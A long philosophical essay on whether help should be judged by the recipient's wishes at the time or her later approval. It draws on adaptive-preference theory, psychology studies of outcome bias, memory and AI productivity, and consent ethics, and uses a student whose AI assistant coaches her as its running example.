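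The accounts of adaptive preference give different verdicts on the clown and on the contented student.

| Account | The old clown | The contented student |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Adaptive if he came to prefer clowning because other work was closed to him | Adaptive only if she stopped caring because she had fallen too far behind |
| Colburn | Not adaptive if he can admit why he loves clowning and still love it | Not adaptive if she can admit why she lost interest and still not mind |
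| Sen | Adaptive if injury and narrow prospects taught him to expect little | Not adaptive, since she isn't deprived |
| Nussbaum | Adaptive, since his father violated his bodily integrity and damaged his health | Not adaptive, since a person can do without a university statistics course |
| Khader | Suspect, but someone should discuss it with him | Not adaptive, for the same reason as on Nussbaum's account |
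| Bruckner | Rational if he endorses it on reflection | Rational if she endorses it on reflection |

The clown does better than one might expect on Colburn's account, because he told a television audience what his father did and why, and was still pleased about it. But he may not have been aware of everything. He could have known that he became a great clown because his father broke his legs, yet never considered whether he loved clowning because he had no choice.

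Howard wants to give the father a reason he could accept without agreeing that an ordinary walk is better than a funny one, so she adopts Elster's account. The father has to admit that breaking his son's legs will close off many possible lives, since the point is to make his son a clown and nothing else. He must then also admit that his son's later gladness might just be a way of coping. Since he can't tell such gladness from resignation, he can't use it to justify breaking his son's legs, even if he is right to be glad about his own broken legs.

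Howard predicts that the son would also be glad, and reasonably so, if his father left him alone. Her comparison test can't decide between the two options, because the son would regret neither. Her argument depends on trusting his gladness in one case and discounting it as possibly adaptive in the other.

The father might object that this is unfair, since a boy with sound legs will never be a Fratellini clown of the old kind, and perhaps he too will come to accept the life left to him. Every upbringing closes off something, and a child who spends her afternoons at the piano won't become a gymnast. One could reply that sound legs leave far more options open than broken ones, but this requires counting or weighing options, and the father might insist that one magnificent career is worth a hundred ordinary ones. Refuting him takes a judgment about which options matter, the kind of judgment Howard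 had hoped to avoid.

The difficulty is greater for Stevie, the deaf baby whose parents are considering a cochlear implant. Howard argues that his mother can reasonably deny that going without the implant reduces his options. Going without it makes some goals harder to reach, but much of the hardship comes from how other people treat deafness. Howard mentions Martha's Vineyard, the Massachusetts island where deafness wasn't a disability from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth. If Stevie's mother treats unjust obstacles as a fixed part of being deaf, she may limit his prospects herself. Harman, who thinks deafness limits a person's possibilities, would presumably disagree. So whether Stevie's later gladness looks adaptive depends on who is right about deafness, which is a question his gladness might have helped to settle.

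Bruckner's defense doesn't justify what the father did either. It may be entirely rational for the old man to love his work and look back without bitterness, and talking him out of it would do him no good. But that only concerns how he should live now. It gives his father no reason to have broken his legs, just as the fox's peace of mind gives nobody a reason to move the grapes higher. In a related argument, Barnes says that a disabled life can be as good as any other, but that this doesn't make it permissible to disable someone.

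Nearly all of these accounts fail to cover the student's case. Most look for deprivation or closed options, but the assistant gave her an extra option that she was free to ignore. By Elster's reasoning, necessity didn't form her preference as long as she could still have done the assignments herself. By November, she may no longer have been able to. She did what the fox did if she tried to follow a lecture, couldn't, and then decided that statistics was dull anyway, but not if her interest had simply faded by October while she was busy with other things. She would be equally content in December either way, so a survey of her satisfaction alone would not reveal which had happened.

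### Accepting or screening the later verdict

If later approval counts however it came about, a helper can justify almost anything by making sure that the person approves afterwards. The clown's father then did nothing wrong, and Rawls's psychiatrist need only make sure that his treatment works. A preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* makes the same point about satisfying desires. If people's preferences adapt without limit, whatever anyone does will satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them gives no guidance.

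The alternative is to screen later verdicts and discard the ones that came about in the wrong way. This makes the test less appealing to anyone who liked it because it seemed to leave the decision with the person helped, since someone else now decides whether her approval counts. That might be a doctor, a parent or a company, and sometimes it will be the helper. A helper could also be tempted to screen selectively, accepting thanks at face value and blaming complaints on illness or bad influences. A fair screen has to apply to regret as well as approval, because other people can influence both. A father, for example, can teach his daughter to resent her mother's strictness.

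Screening can be less intrusive than this suggests. A court can cancel a contract signed under threat without deciding what price the signer should have asked. Likewise, people can discount a brainwashed patient's approval without claiming to know what she ought to believe. Chwang, Ronald Dworkin, Colburn and Christman all look mainly at how a person reached her verdict, which leaves her more authority than Nussbaum's list of capabilities does. But discarding the patient's approval doesn't reveal what she would have thought without the treatment. To judge whether the treatment was justified, people then have to rely on something else, such as what she wanted beforehand or whether it did her any good.

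Christman and Khader involve the person herself most, since on both accounts someone could explain to her how her preference arose and ask what she thinks of it. Suppose someone does this with the contented student, and she says she doesn't mind. If her response settles the matter, then a term of written answers is being judged by an opinion it helped to produce. If it doesn't, because she never learned enough statistics to know what she gave up, then someone who does know statistics is deciding what she should have wanted.

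## Errors in the later verdict

A later verdict can be wrong even if the help didn't change the person's values. Suppose the student wants to understand statistics and pass the exam, both in September and in December. To judge the help, she still has to remember what it was like, decide whether it was a sensible choice, and work out how much difference it made. Psychologists have found that people make fairly predictable errors in all three.

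### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student rated the case twice, far apart in the questionnaire, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying.

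Students in a study by Baron and Hershey gave a physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information both times. Across the seven matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

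In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) replicated the bypass result online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. Ratings averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought that people *should* take the outcome into account, so their ratings may have reflected a considered view and not a slip. That view is hard to defend in this case, because the physician couldn't have known whether his patient would be among the 8%.

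Failure also lowered the physician's rating more than the patient's. When the operation succeeded, participants thought equally well of the decision whoever had made it. When it failed, they gave 0.90 to a patient who had chosen the operation himself and 0.45 to a physician who had chosen it for him. They were judging strangers, so the student might react differently to her own exam. But if she reacts this way, she will blame an assistant that coached her against her wishes more for bad luck than she would blame herself if she had chosen the same coaching.

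Judging a decision by its result isn't always a mistake. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can treat a bad result as a clue that the decision maker knew too little or thought badly. If the student doesn't know why the assistant coached her, failing the exam gives her some reason to suspect that it misunderstood her course. But if it told her in September what it expected and why, her mark adds much less to what she already knows.

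Suppose the course covers ten topics, the coaching leaves her able to handle seven, and the exam has questions on five. If all five are among those seven, she passes and is grateful. If the five include the three she never mastered, she fails and wishes the assistant had just written the assignment and left her evening free. She received the same help and learned the same amount in both cases, so her verdict depends on which questions the examiner happened to pick.

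### Remembered discomfort

Whether help was worth having depends partly on what it was like to go through, and people remember this imperfectly. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, 1993) describes an experiment in which people watched films, including a very unpleasant one of an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers recorded their feelings throughout and gave an overall rating at the end. This rating closely followed a weighted average of their feelings at the most intense moment and at the final one, and the length of the film made no separate difference. Psychologists call this the peak-end pattern.

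Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor finished by letting the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes, which made the last few minutes milder. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute. Once the sedation had worn off, they rated their total discomfort on another ten-point scale. The average discomfort rating was 4.4 for patients with the milder ending and 4.9 for the others.

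The clearest sign of error is that the length of the procedure had little bearing on patients' ratings. They were rating total discomfort, and longer procedures generally involved more pain in total, yet the correlation between their ratings and the procedure's length was only 0.10 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The patients remembered the intensity of the pain fairly well. Average pain predicted their memories best, at 0.56, ahead of the worst moment at 0.44 and the last few minutes at 0.33, so the peak-end pattern was weaker here than the films suggest.

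The patients gave their ratings soon after the procedure, so this error can distort a verdict given just after the help as well as a later one. The student may remember that the coaching was tedious but give little weight to whether it lasted one hour or three. A tutor who ends each session with an easy problem might also leave her with a better memory of it without teaching her any more.

Redelmeier and colleagues had a good reason to improve patients' memory of a colonoscopy, since those who remember it as less awful may be more willing to have another. Over about the next five years, 53% of the patients with the milder ending came back for one, compared with 48% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, although it became statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories.

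### Choices that cannot be undone

Gilbert and Ebert ran a photography course for 64 Harvard undergraduates (*Decisions and Revisions*, 2002). Each student printed two photographs that meant something to them, kept one and gave up the other. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, while for others the choice was final. The researchers asked them two and nine days after the session how much they liked the print they had kept. A separate group only predicted how they would feel.

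In Gilbert and Ebert's study, students who could swap their prints liked them less than students who couldn't. Students asked to predict the result had expected no difference. Chance decided who could swap, so the extra liking can't be due to better prints. Gilbert and Ebert think that people look for the good in an outcome once they are stuck with it, and keep looking for flaws while they can still exchange it.

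Growing fond of a photograph is fine, but the fondness isn't evidence of having picked the better one. Similarly, a patient may come to terms with an operation partly because nobody can reverse it, and then conclude that the surgeon's advice was good. The student could have left the coaching at any time and switched to a different assistant, so she might judge it more harshly than an identical class she had to attend, though few people would consider this a reason to make such classes compulsory.

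Other researchers have found the same effect. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016) reviews the research and concludes that reversible choices consistently leave people less satisfied and more regretful than final ones. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reports three studies of why this happens. After a final choice, people more easily recalled the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one. These studies test the idea in new ways instead of repeating the photography course, so they support the general effect more than its size in the original experiment.

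In a related 2010 study, Spike Lee and Norbert Schwarz reported that people feel less need to justify a choice after washing their hands. *Washing Away Postdecisional Dissonance*, an entry in the FORRT replication database, lists one attempt to repeat the result, which failed.

People can also misremember the option they chose as having merits it never had. In experiments that Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson published in 2000, people chose between two options, each with a list of good and bad features. When they later recalled the features, they tended to attribute good ones to the option they had chosen and bad ones to the other.

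Effort seems to have a similar effect. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had 63 college women join a discussion group. Some first had to read obscene words aloud to the experimenter, and they later rated a dull discussion more favorably than women who had an easier test or none. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson got the same result in 1966, using electric shocks instead of the reading.

These two tendencies would bias the statistics student toward different kinds of help. If she got the written answer she asked for, she is likely to remember it more favorably because she chose it. If she was coached instead, she may value the coaching more because she endured three hours of it, even though she didn't choose it. Her later thanks or contentment could be somewhat inflated in either case.

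### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, has compared people's opinions of AI help with its actual effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, each taking about two hours. When they could use AI, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time.

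The developers predicted that AI would cut their completion time by 24%. After finishing the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Experts who had only read about the study were further off. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning researchers predicted a 38% cut.

The developers could say fairly accurately how long their work took, but they were wrong about the difference AI made to it. Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without, and the measured slowdown comes from their own reports of how long they spent on each task.

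Screen recordings showed that when developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output or doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. If it did, they may have wrongly inferred that it also took less time, though Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this explanation unclear.

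The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Its participants were also experts working on large projects they knew very well, where AI had less to add than it might for beginners or on unfamiliar projects.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026 but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

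The second trial makes it more likely that the tools now save time, but it doesn't make the estimates from 2025 more reliable. A developer who said in both years that AI saved him a fifth of his time was probably wrong the first time and may have been right the second. His opinion was not good evidence either time, because he would have given it whether or not it was true.

### The path not taken

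In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Respondents have to imagine the answer, because the month without AI never happened, and their answers differ considerably depending on how the question is asked. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but on questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects that people spend some of their time on tasks that AI makes quick but that matter less, such as building an interactive data dashboard. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

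The student has the same problem when she looks back. Let *Y*₁ be the mark she would get after coaching and *Y*₀ the mark she would get on the same exam after a written answer. The effect of coaching her instead of writing the assignment is

*Y*₁ − *Y*₀,

and she will only ever see one of these marks. Suppose she is coached and gets 62. If she thinks she would otherwise have got 40, she will credit the coaching with 22 marks. But perhaps a written answer would have alarmed her into studying the week before the exam, and she would have got 58. The coaching was then worth only 4 marks. Everything she remembers is consistent with either figure.

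Comparing many students can show the average effect of coaching, but not its effect on any one student. Suppose that 70 out of 100 students pass if an assistant coaches them and 40 pass if it writes their assignments, and that coaching never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have passed. If all 100 are coached, the 70 who pass have reason to be pleased, but 40 of them would have passed anyway. The 30 who fail may blame the coaching, but they would also have failed if the assistant had written their assignments. A student who passes can't tell from her own result whether she is one of the 30 who passed because of the coaching.

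Each developer in Becker and colleagues' study did many tasks, some with AI and some without, so the researchers could compare the two instead of guessing what would have happened otherwise. The student takes this exam only once and has no such comparison, so judging whether the help worked requires a guess.

Even if she could find out what would have happened, she might not judge the assistant more fairly. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey described a man who chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. The gamble's result shows how much he gained or lost by his choice, but not whether he chose well, since he couldn't have known it when he chose.

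### What each verdict gets right

Predictions can also be wrong, so these errors don't show that the verdict at the time is more reliable. The developers' predictions were at least as wrong as their later estimates. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that people overestimate how strongly they will react to events and for how long, partly because they don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reports that people usually predict correctly whether something will make them feel good or bad, but are much worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be.

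Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They suggest that people judge a choice in advance by the outcome they expect, much as they judge past choices by the outcome they got. A student who expects to fail could therefore undervalue coaching, even if it would raise her chances as much as anyone else's.

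It therefore makes more sense to ask what each verdict gets right. On the night of the assignment, the student knows better than she will later how tiresome the coaching is and how much of her evening it has taken, but she can't yet know whether it will get her through the exam.

A student's report in December is good evidence of whether the help she received met an aim she stated beforehand. If she wrote in September that she wanted to pass and to be able to choose the right test unaided, she can look at her mark and try a fresh problem. The written aim keeps her from misremembering what she wanted, and the fresh problem guards against her overestimating what she understands. Similarly, a developer can report that a program works, and a patient can report that the pain has gone.

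Her later report is poor evidence of how much the help affected the result. She knows that she passed, but she can only guess how she would have done without the coaching. The former patients who told William Gardner and colleagues that they had needed the hospital were making a similar guess, since none of them knew how they would have fared at home.

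## The authority of the verdict at the time

On the night of the assignment, the student knows less about the consequences of the help than she will in December. She may still be the one entitled to decide what help she gets, because a right to decide doesn't depend on knowing best. Defenders of the verdict at the time can also argue that she knows her own aims, that only an objection made while the help is being given can stop a helper, and that how help feels is part of its worth.

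### The choice is hers to make

In *On Liberty*, Mill holds that society may use power over a competent adult against her will only to prevent harm to others, not for her own good. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compares a person's authority over her own life to a state's authority over its territory. A state doesn't lose its independence by governing itself badly, and a person can likewise be entitled to make a choice that is bad for her. On this view, the student doesn't have to show that asking for a written answer is wise.

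Feinberg does allow others to interfere with a choice that isn't voluntary enough to really be the person's own. According to Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, the standard examples are choices made while drunk, in ignorance, or because of a serious psychological disorder, and Feinberg adds powerful passions such as rage and gripping moods such as depression. The student is only tired and annoyed. She doesn't know how the exam will go, but if that were enough to disqualify her choice, hardly anyone's choices would be protected. Presumably her ignorance matters only if, like the man on the unsafe bridge, she lacks a fact that someone else has. In that case, the helper can usually just tell her.

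This argument explains why the choice belongs to the student and not to the helper, but it doesn't explain why it belongs to her *now*. As Dougherty points out, the decisions she made last month were hers too, and someone who acted on them would still be letting her govern her own life. One possible answer is that each stage of a person's life has its own moral standing, so only the present stage can consent to what happens to it. Dougherty rejects this because it would make it wrong to give a willing woman a fashionable tattoo she will one day tire of, since her later stage hasn't agreed to it. It would also prevent people from binding themselves by promises, because nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf.

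An assistant still has a practical reason to listen to the student now. It can't consult her later self on the night of the assignment, so if it claims to act for that later self, it is acting on its own forecast of what she will think. Her present judgment may have no higher standing than her later one, but an assistant that overrides it is substituting its own judgment for hers.

### She knows her own aims

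Mill also argues that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The student knows whether she is taking statistics to become an epidemiologist or to satisfy a requirement, while the assistant has to guess or ask. In Dougherty's view, she is the final authority on what she wants now. But she has to rely on memory to say what she wanted last month, and someone who was there may remember it differently.

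But she can know her aims without knowing how to achieve them. She may be certain that she wants to pass and wrong that a written answer will help. Her self-knowledge is therefore a better reason to let her set the goal than to let her choose the kind of help. It also gives her authority only as long as nobody knows her aims better than she does. A sister who has watched her ask for shortcuts every term and regret each of them might reasonably claim to. Feinberg's argument doesn't have this weakness, since a person's sovereignty doesn't lapse when someone else understands her better.

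### Only a present objection can stop the helper

If the student complains in December, after the coaching is over, she may get an apology or a refund, but she can't get the evening back. An objection protects her only if the helper has to respect it when she makes it.

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, describes a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting how patients will react, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him. In another version, the patient is upset at first but no longer minds after a few years. Chwang's account of later consent would imply that the surgeon did nothing wrong in that case, which Sun finds implausible.

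A real case is harder because the woman approved of what was done to her both beforehand and afterwards. In a video from 2013, Jessica stands on a cliff, attached to a rope, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend Clayton not to push her, but he does. She later explained that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he did. Sun argues that Clayton still wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent. Sun thinks consent should be hard to give and easy to withdraw, because touching someone who hasn't agreed can seriously wrong her, while leaving alone someone who has agreed does not.

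Jessica was terrified, which raises the question of whether fear makes a refusal less authoritative. Dougherty finds it plausible that a surgeon may continue when a patient who agreed to an operation without anesthetic begs him to stop because of the pain. Sun disagrees, arguing that pain and fear are good reasons to withdraw consent and that calm people tend to underestimate how much these feelings will matter. Wilson and Gilbert's finding that people usually overestimate their reactions seems to count against Sun's second claim, although it may not hold for terror at the edge of a cliff.

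Sun limits the argument to serious cases of letting others touch or control one's body, and says that consent to the use of property may work differently. An evening with a software assistant is very different from the cases of the two patients and Jessica. An objection is also only a veto. If the student tells the assistant to stop coaching her, it should stop, but her objection doesn't show that it must write the assignment.

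### How the help feels

The student was annoyed throughout the three hours of coaching, and being thankful in December doesn't make those hours any more pleasant.

In a much more serious example, Sun imagines a woman who has told her family that she would want medical help if she were ever suicidal, even if this meant committing her to a hospital against her will. During a breakdown she begs them not to do it, and her pleas become so violent that the doctors lock her in a room alone. Sun accepts that people in such danger should get care, by force if necessary. But her family is left feeling something like guilt, which Sun thinks is morally significant. If Sun is right, what the woman goes through counts against the treatment even if she asked for it beforehand and will endorse it afterwards. It is a reason to find a gentler way of keeping her safe, though perhaps not a reason to let her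 go.

How help feels can't be all that matters, since painful dental treatment can still help. On another view, help benefits a person by giving her what she wants, but only if she wants it at the time. The coaching then couldn't have benefited the student directly, since she didn't want it. In *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Choo (2025) argues against this view using the example of Helen, who loved singing karaoke at university but didn't care how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, this benefits her at fifty, when she has the wish. Similarly, if in December the student wants to have worked through the problems herself, having done so benefits her then.

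Choo treats wishes about the future differently. In one example, Gary wants to live in Japan when he is twenty-one but loses interest, and his company sends him there when he is thirty. Choo thinks living there does not in itself benefit him, because he no longer wants it. By the same reasoning, if the student no longer wants to understand statistics, understanding it does not in itself benefit her, although it might still get her a job.

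On Choo's view, whether help benefited someone can depend more on her later wishes than on the wishes she had when she received it. But not everyone will share the intuition that Helen benefits even if she never finds out how well she sang. The view also makes it easy for a helper to benefit someone by instilling the right wishes in her. If the clown came to want his father to have broken his legs, the injury would to that extent be good for him.

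### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote a book about nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people's choices without taking any option away. An employer might enroll its staff in a pension plan automatically but let them leave if they want. Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves." This seems to let people decide what is good for them, but it doesn't specify when they should judge.

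Sugden argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of this standard. The first covers people who already want to make a certain choice but lack the self-control, such as smokers who are trying to quit. It respects their judgment but applies to relatively few cases. The second refers to what people would prefer if they were fully informed and made no errors. It applies to many more cases, but someone else has to work out what they would prefer.

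Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, responds that in many cases the timing makes no difference, because the person approves of the nudge both before and after it. Edna has long meant to join her university's pension plan and is glad when it enrolls her automatically. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and manages to after the government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets. The timing does matter for Jonathan, who likes talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings persuade him to stop. Afterwards, he can't imagine why anyone would do it.

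Sunstein finds it harder to apply the standard to Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure about having an operation. Thomas has the operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing it, but refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. He is happy with his decision either way, so the doctor can't use his approval to decide which advice to give. Sunstein concludes that someone has to ask directly which option would be better for Thomas, or find out what well-informed patients choose. He still thinks later approval is useful for ruling out nudges that people dislike. He treats welfare as the ultimate aim, and people's own judgments as a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge promotes it.

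Sugden (2017), in a reply also titled *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, objects that Thomas may not have a stable opinion afterwards either. Just before the operation, he might read a medical website that emphasizes the risks and wish he had refused. Sugden argues that because Thomas's judgment depends on how the options look to him at a given moment, it can't determine how the doctor ought to present them.

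This is a problem for the verdict at the time as well. The student asks for a finished assignment when it is due in the morning, but she might have chosen coaching if someone had asked her in the first week of term. The timing of an answer doesn't make it more truly hers. Sugden's point weakens the argument that she knows her own aims, since she may have no settled aim on some questions. It weakens the argument about objections less, because people need to be able to stop a helper even when their reasons for objecting are unstable.

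If people often recognize that they lack self-control, many of these conflicts are easier to resolve, because a helper can follow the aims they already acknowledge. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that the question sets a very low bar and nudges respondents by first telling them that many people believe they have such an issue. He prefers to look at what people do. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts each week, or roughly one user in 900. This rate probably understates how many gamblers want more self-control, since someone who lacks it may also fail to press the button.

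### Changing one's mind repeatedly

Tziporah Kasachkoff raises a puzzle for anyone who relies on later gratitude. A person may become thankful for something done to him, then regret it after his values change again. Kasachkoff asks whether there is any limit to how many times such changes can revise our judgment of what was done. The student could resent the coaching in October, be thankful for it when she passes, and decide at thirty that she should have spent her evenings with friends.

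Chwang answers that people also change their minds repeatedly before an act, so prior consent faces the same puzzle. A helper can't always solve it by following the last opinion before the act, because the person may have refused yesterday when sober and agreed a moment ago when drunk. Chwang adds that a defender of later consent could just as easily pick the first opinion after the act. He also imagines someone who changes her mind at ever shorter intervals as the act approaches, so that she has no last opinion.

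Chwang is right that defenders of prior consent need a rule too, but he admits that the problem becomes more burdensome once later opinions count. A person's opinions about a past act can keep changing for as long as she lives. A helper who follows what the person wants now at least has an answer to act on, and can often stop if that person changes her mind.

When a person's earlier and later decisions conflict, Feinberg gives priority to the one she made most voluntarily, and perhaps to the earlier one if there is a tie. This rule may favor the later verdict more than one would expect from a defender of sovereignty. In December the student is rested and knows how the exam went, so her judgment then could well be more voluntary than the one she made at midnight. Chwang doubts that the most voluntary decision should always take priority. He imagines a creature that usually likes wearing its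 red hat but, in a single five-minute spell of lucidity, decides the hat is demeaning and orders others never to let it wear the hat again. He has no strong intuition about whether they should obey.

Gerald Dworkin suggests that a person's earlier consent should prevail if she explicitly ruled out changing her mind. Chwang's counterexample is a mildly senile man who no longer wants euthanasia, although he asked for it when he was well, for exactly this situation. It is hard to believe that anyone may now kill him.

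John Davis proposed another solution in a 2004 article. When two of a person's preferences conflict, she may have a third about which one others should satisfy, and Davis thinks respecting her autonomy means following the third. She need not have it when others act, because they can respect a wish long before or after she has it, just as people can celebrate an event long after it happens. A woman developing dementia may form the third preference while she is still competent, and a man with psychosis may form it after he recovers. If he then says that doctors should have followed his later judgment instead of his refusal, Davis could defend treating him without claiming that his thanks waived a right.

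This works best when the person can form a preference about how to resolve the conflict at only one of the two times. The student can form one at both, and the two may also conflict. At midnight she may say the assistant should follow what she wants now, and in December she may say it should have followed what she would want later.

Dougherty asks which rule people would be better off following, rather than which of a person's opinions is wisest. Under a rule that made consent irrevocable, a man who gave his boyfriend permission to enter his home at any time couldn't withdraw it after they became enemies. A rule that let future consent count would be hard to use, because people can't reliably predict it. Helpers could also try to combine everything a person has said at different times, but nobody knows how. Asking the person what she wants now is much easier, and it leaves less room for honest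 mistakes and dishonest excuses.

Such a rule can be right even though following it sometimes turns out badly, as it might for someone who loses her nerve before a useful operation. But Dougherty acknowledges that a rule's usefulness doesn't fully explain why people must follow it. A full explanation requires a wider moral theory, such as one on which acts are right if they follow the rules with the best results.

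Philosophers also disagree about what state of mind someone must be in for their refusal to count. Dougherty discusses Andy Egan's version of the Odysseus story, in which the Sirens' song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but makes him want to stay and listen to it forever. Dougherty thinks the crew must untie him if he asks, but the audience at a philosophy conference voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up. Many of these philosophers apparently don't think a calm, present judgment is decisive when an outside influence has just changed what someone wants.

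### The Russian nobleman

In the examples of the drunk and of psychosis, something is wrong with the person's judgment at one of the times. Derek Parfit describes a conflict in which the person's judgment isn't obviously impaired at either time. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to receive a large inheritance later in life, and fears that he will have grown more conservative by then. He signs a document that will give the inheritance to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her to regard the man who asks as only "his corrupted later self," and in middle age he does ask her to revoke the document.

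Parfit thinks the wife may plausibly see herself as committed to two different people. Sun takes the case to show that the young man lacked full authority to bind his later self, since otherwise the older man's plea would carry no weight with her. But the promise also carries weight, which is why she is torn. If the later verdict decided the matter, she would have to break her promise just because her husband has changed in the way he feared.

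Some philosophers use ideas like Parfit's to justify certain kinds of paternalism. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023) notes that defenders of paternalism have usually either denied that autonomy always comes first or denied that a particular choice was autonomous. The bioethicist Dominic Wilkinson instead proposes identity-relative paternalism, which holds that if a person's connection to her future self is weak enough, others should stop her from doing to that future self what they could justifiably stop her from doing to someone else. Mill's principle allows interference to prevent harm to others, so on this view it might give less protection to a young man who refuses treatment and will suffer for it decades later.

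The student is too closely connected to the person she will be in December for that later self to count as someone else. Even if decades separated them, treating the later self as another person would be a surprising way to defend her verdict. It would give us a reason to protect her from harm, but her approval would look like a third party's, and a stranger's gratitude can't make it acceptable to have overridden the student.

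### Weighting the selves

Even if the student is the same person throughout, one can also ask how much her later concerns should matter now. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff and doesn't care that he might be in terrible pain later. Parfit thinks that future agony gives him a reason to be careful now. Some philosophers who believe that reasons come from desires disagree, because the hiker has no present desire to avoid it. David Sobel, who also believes that reasons come from desires, holds that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about.

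Shemmer objects to Sobel's principle with the example of someone who will lose his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money. If he doesn't see the attraction of that life now, it is odd to think he must start working toward it. Shemmer thinks future concerns matter now only sometimes, and to different degrees.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to take account of such degrees. The person gives a weight to each of her past, present and future selves, uses those weights to average how much they value each option, and chooses the option with the highest average. Leaving past selves aside, let *w* be the weight on the student's present self, between 0 and 1, so that her later self gets 1 − *w*. The scores below are invented.

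| Help | Present self's score | Later self's score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 8 | 2 | 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w* |
| Coaching | 3 | 9 | 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w* |

Coaching scores higher than the written answers if 9 − 6*w* is greater than 2 + 6*w*, which is true when *w*, the weight she gives her present self, is less than 7/12, or about 58%. If she gives both selves equal weight, she should choose coaching, because her later self gains 7 points from it and her present self loses only 5.

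The result depends on comparing scores from different times. If the student's December scores were closer together, with 4 for the written answers and 7 for coaching, coaching would win only if *w* were below 3/8. She would then choose the written answers at equal weights, although she still preferred coaching in December. It also matters who sets the weights, because Pettigrew's proposal is about people choosing for themselves. An assistant that picked *w* for the student would be deciding for her how much her future should matter.

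Weighting doesn't solve the problem of help that changes what she values. Suppose a term of written answers would produce a later self who is content and scores them 9, while a term of coaching would produce one who scores coaching 9. The averages are then:

- Written answers: 8*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − *w*
- Coaching: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

Written answers now win if *w*, the weight on the present self, is above zero, and the two options tie if it is zero, so reducing *w* can't make coaching win. Each later self gives 9 to the help that produced her, so the later scores cancel out and the student's preference on the night of the assignment decides between the options.

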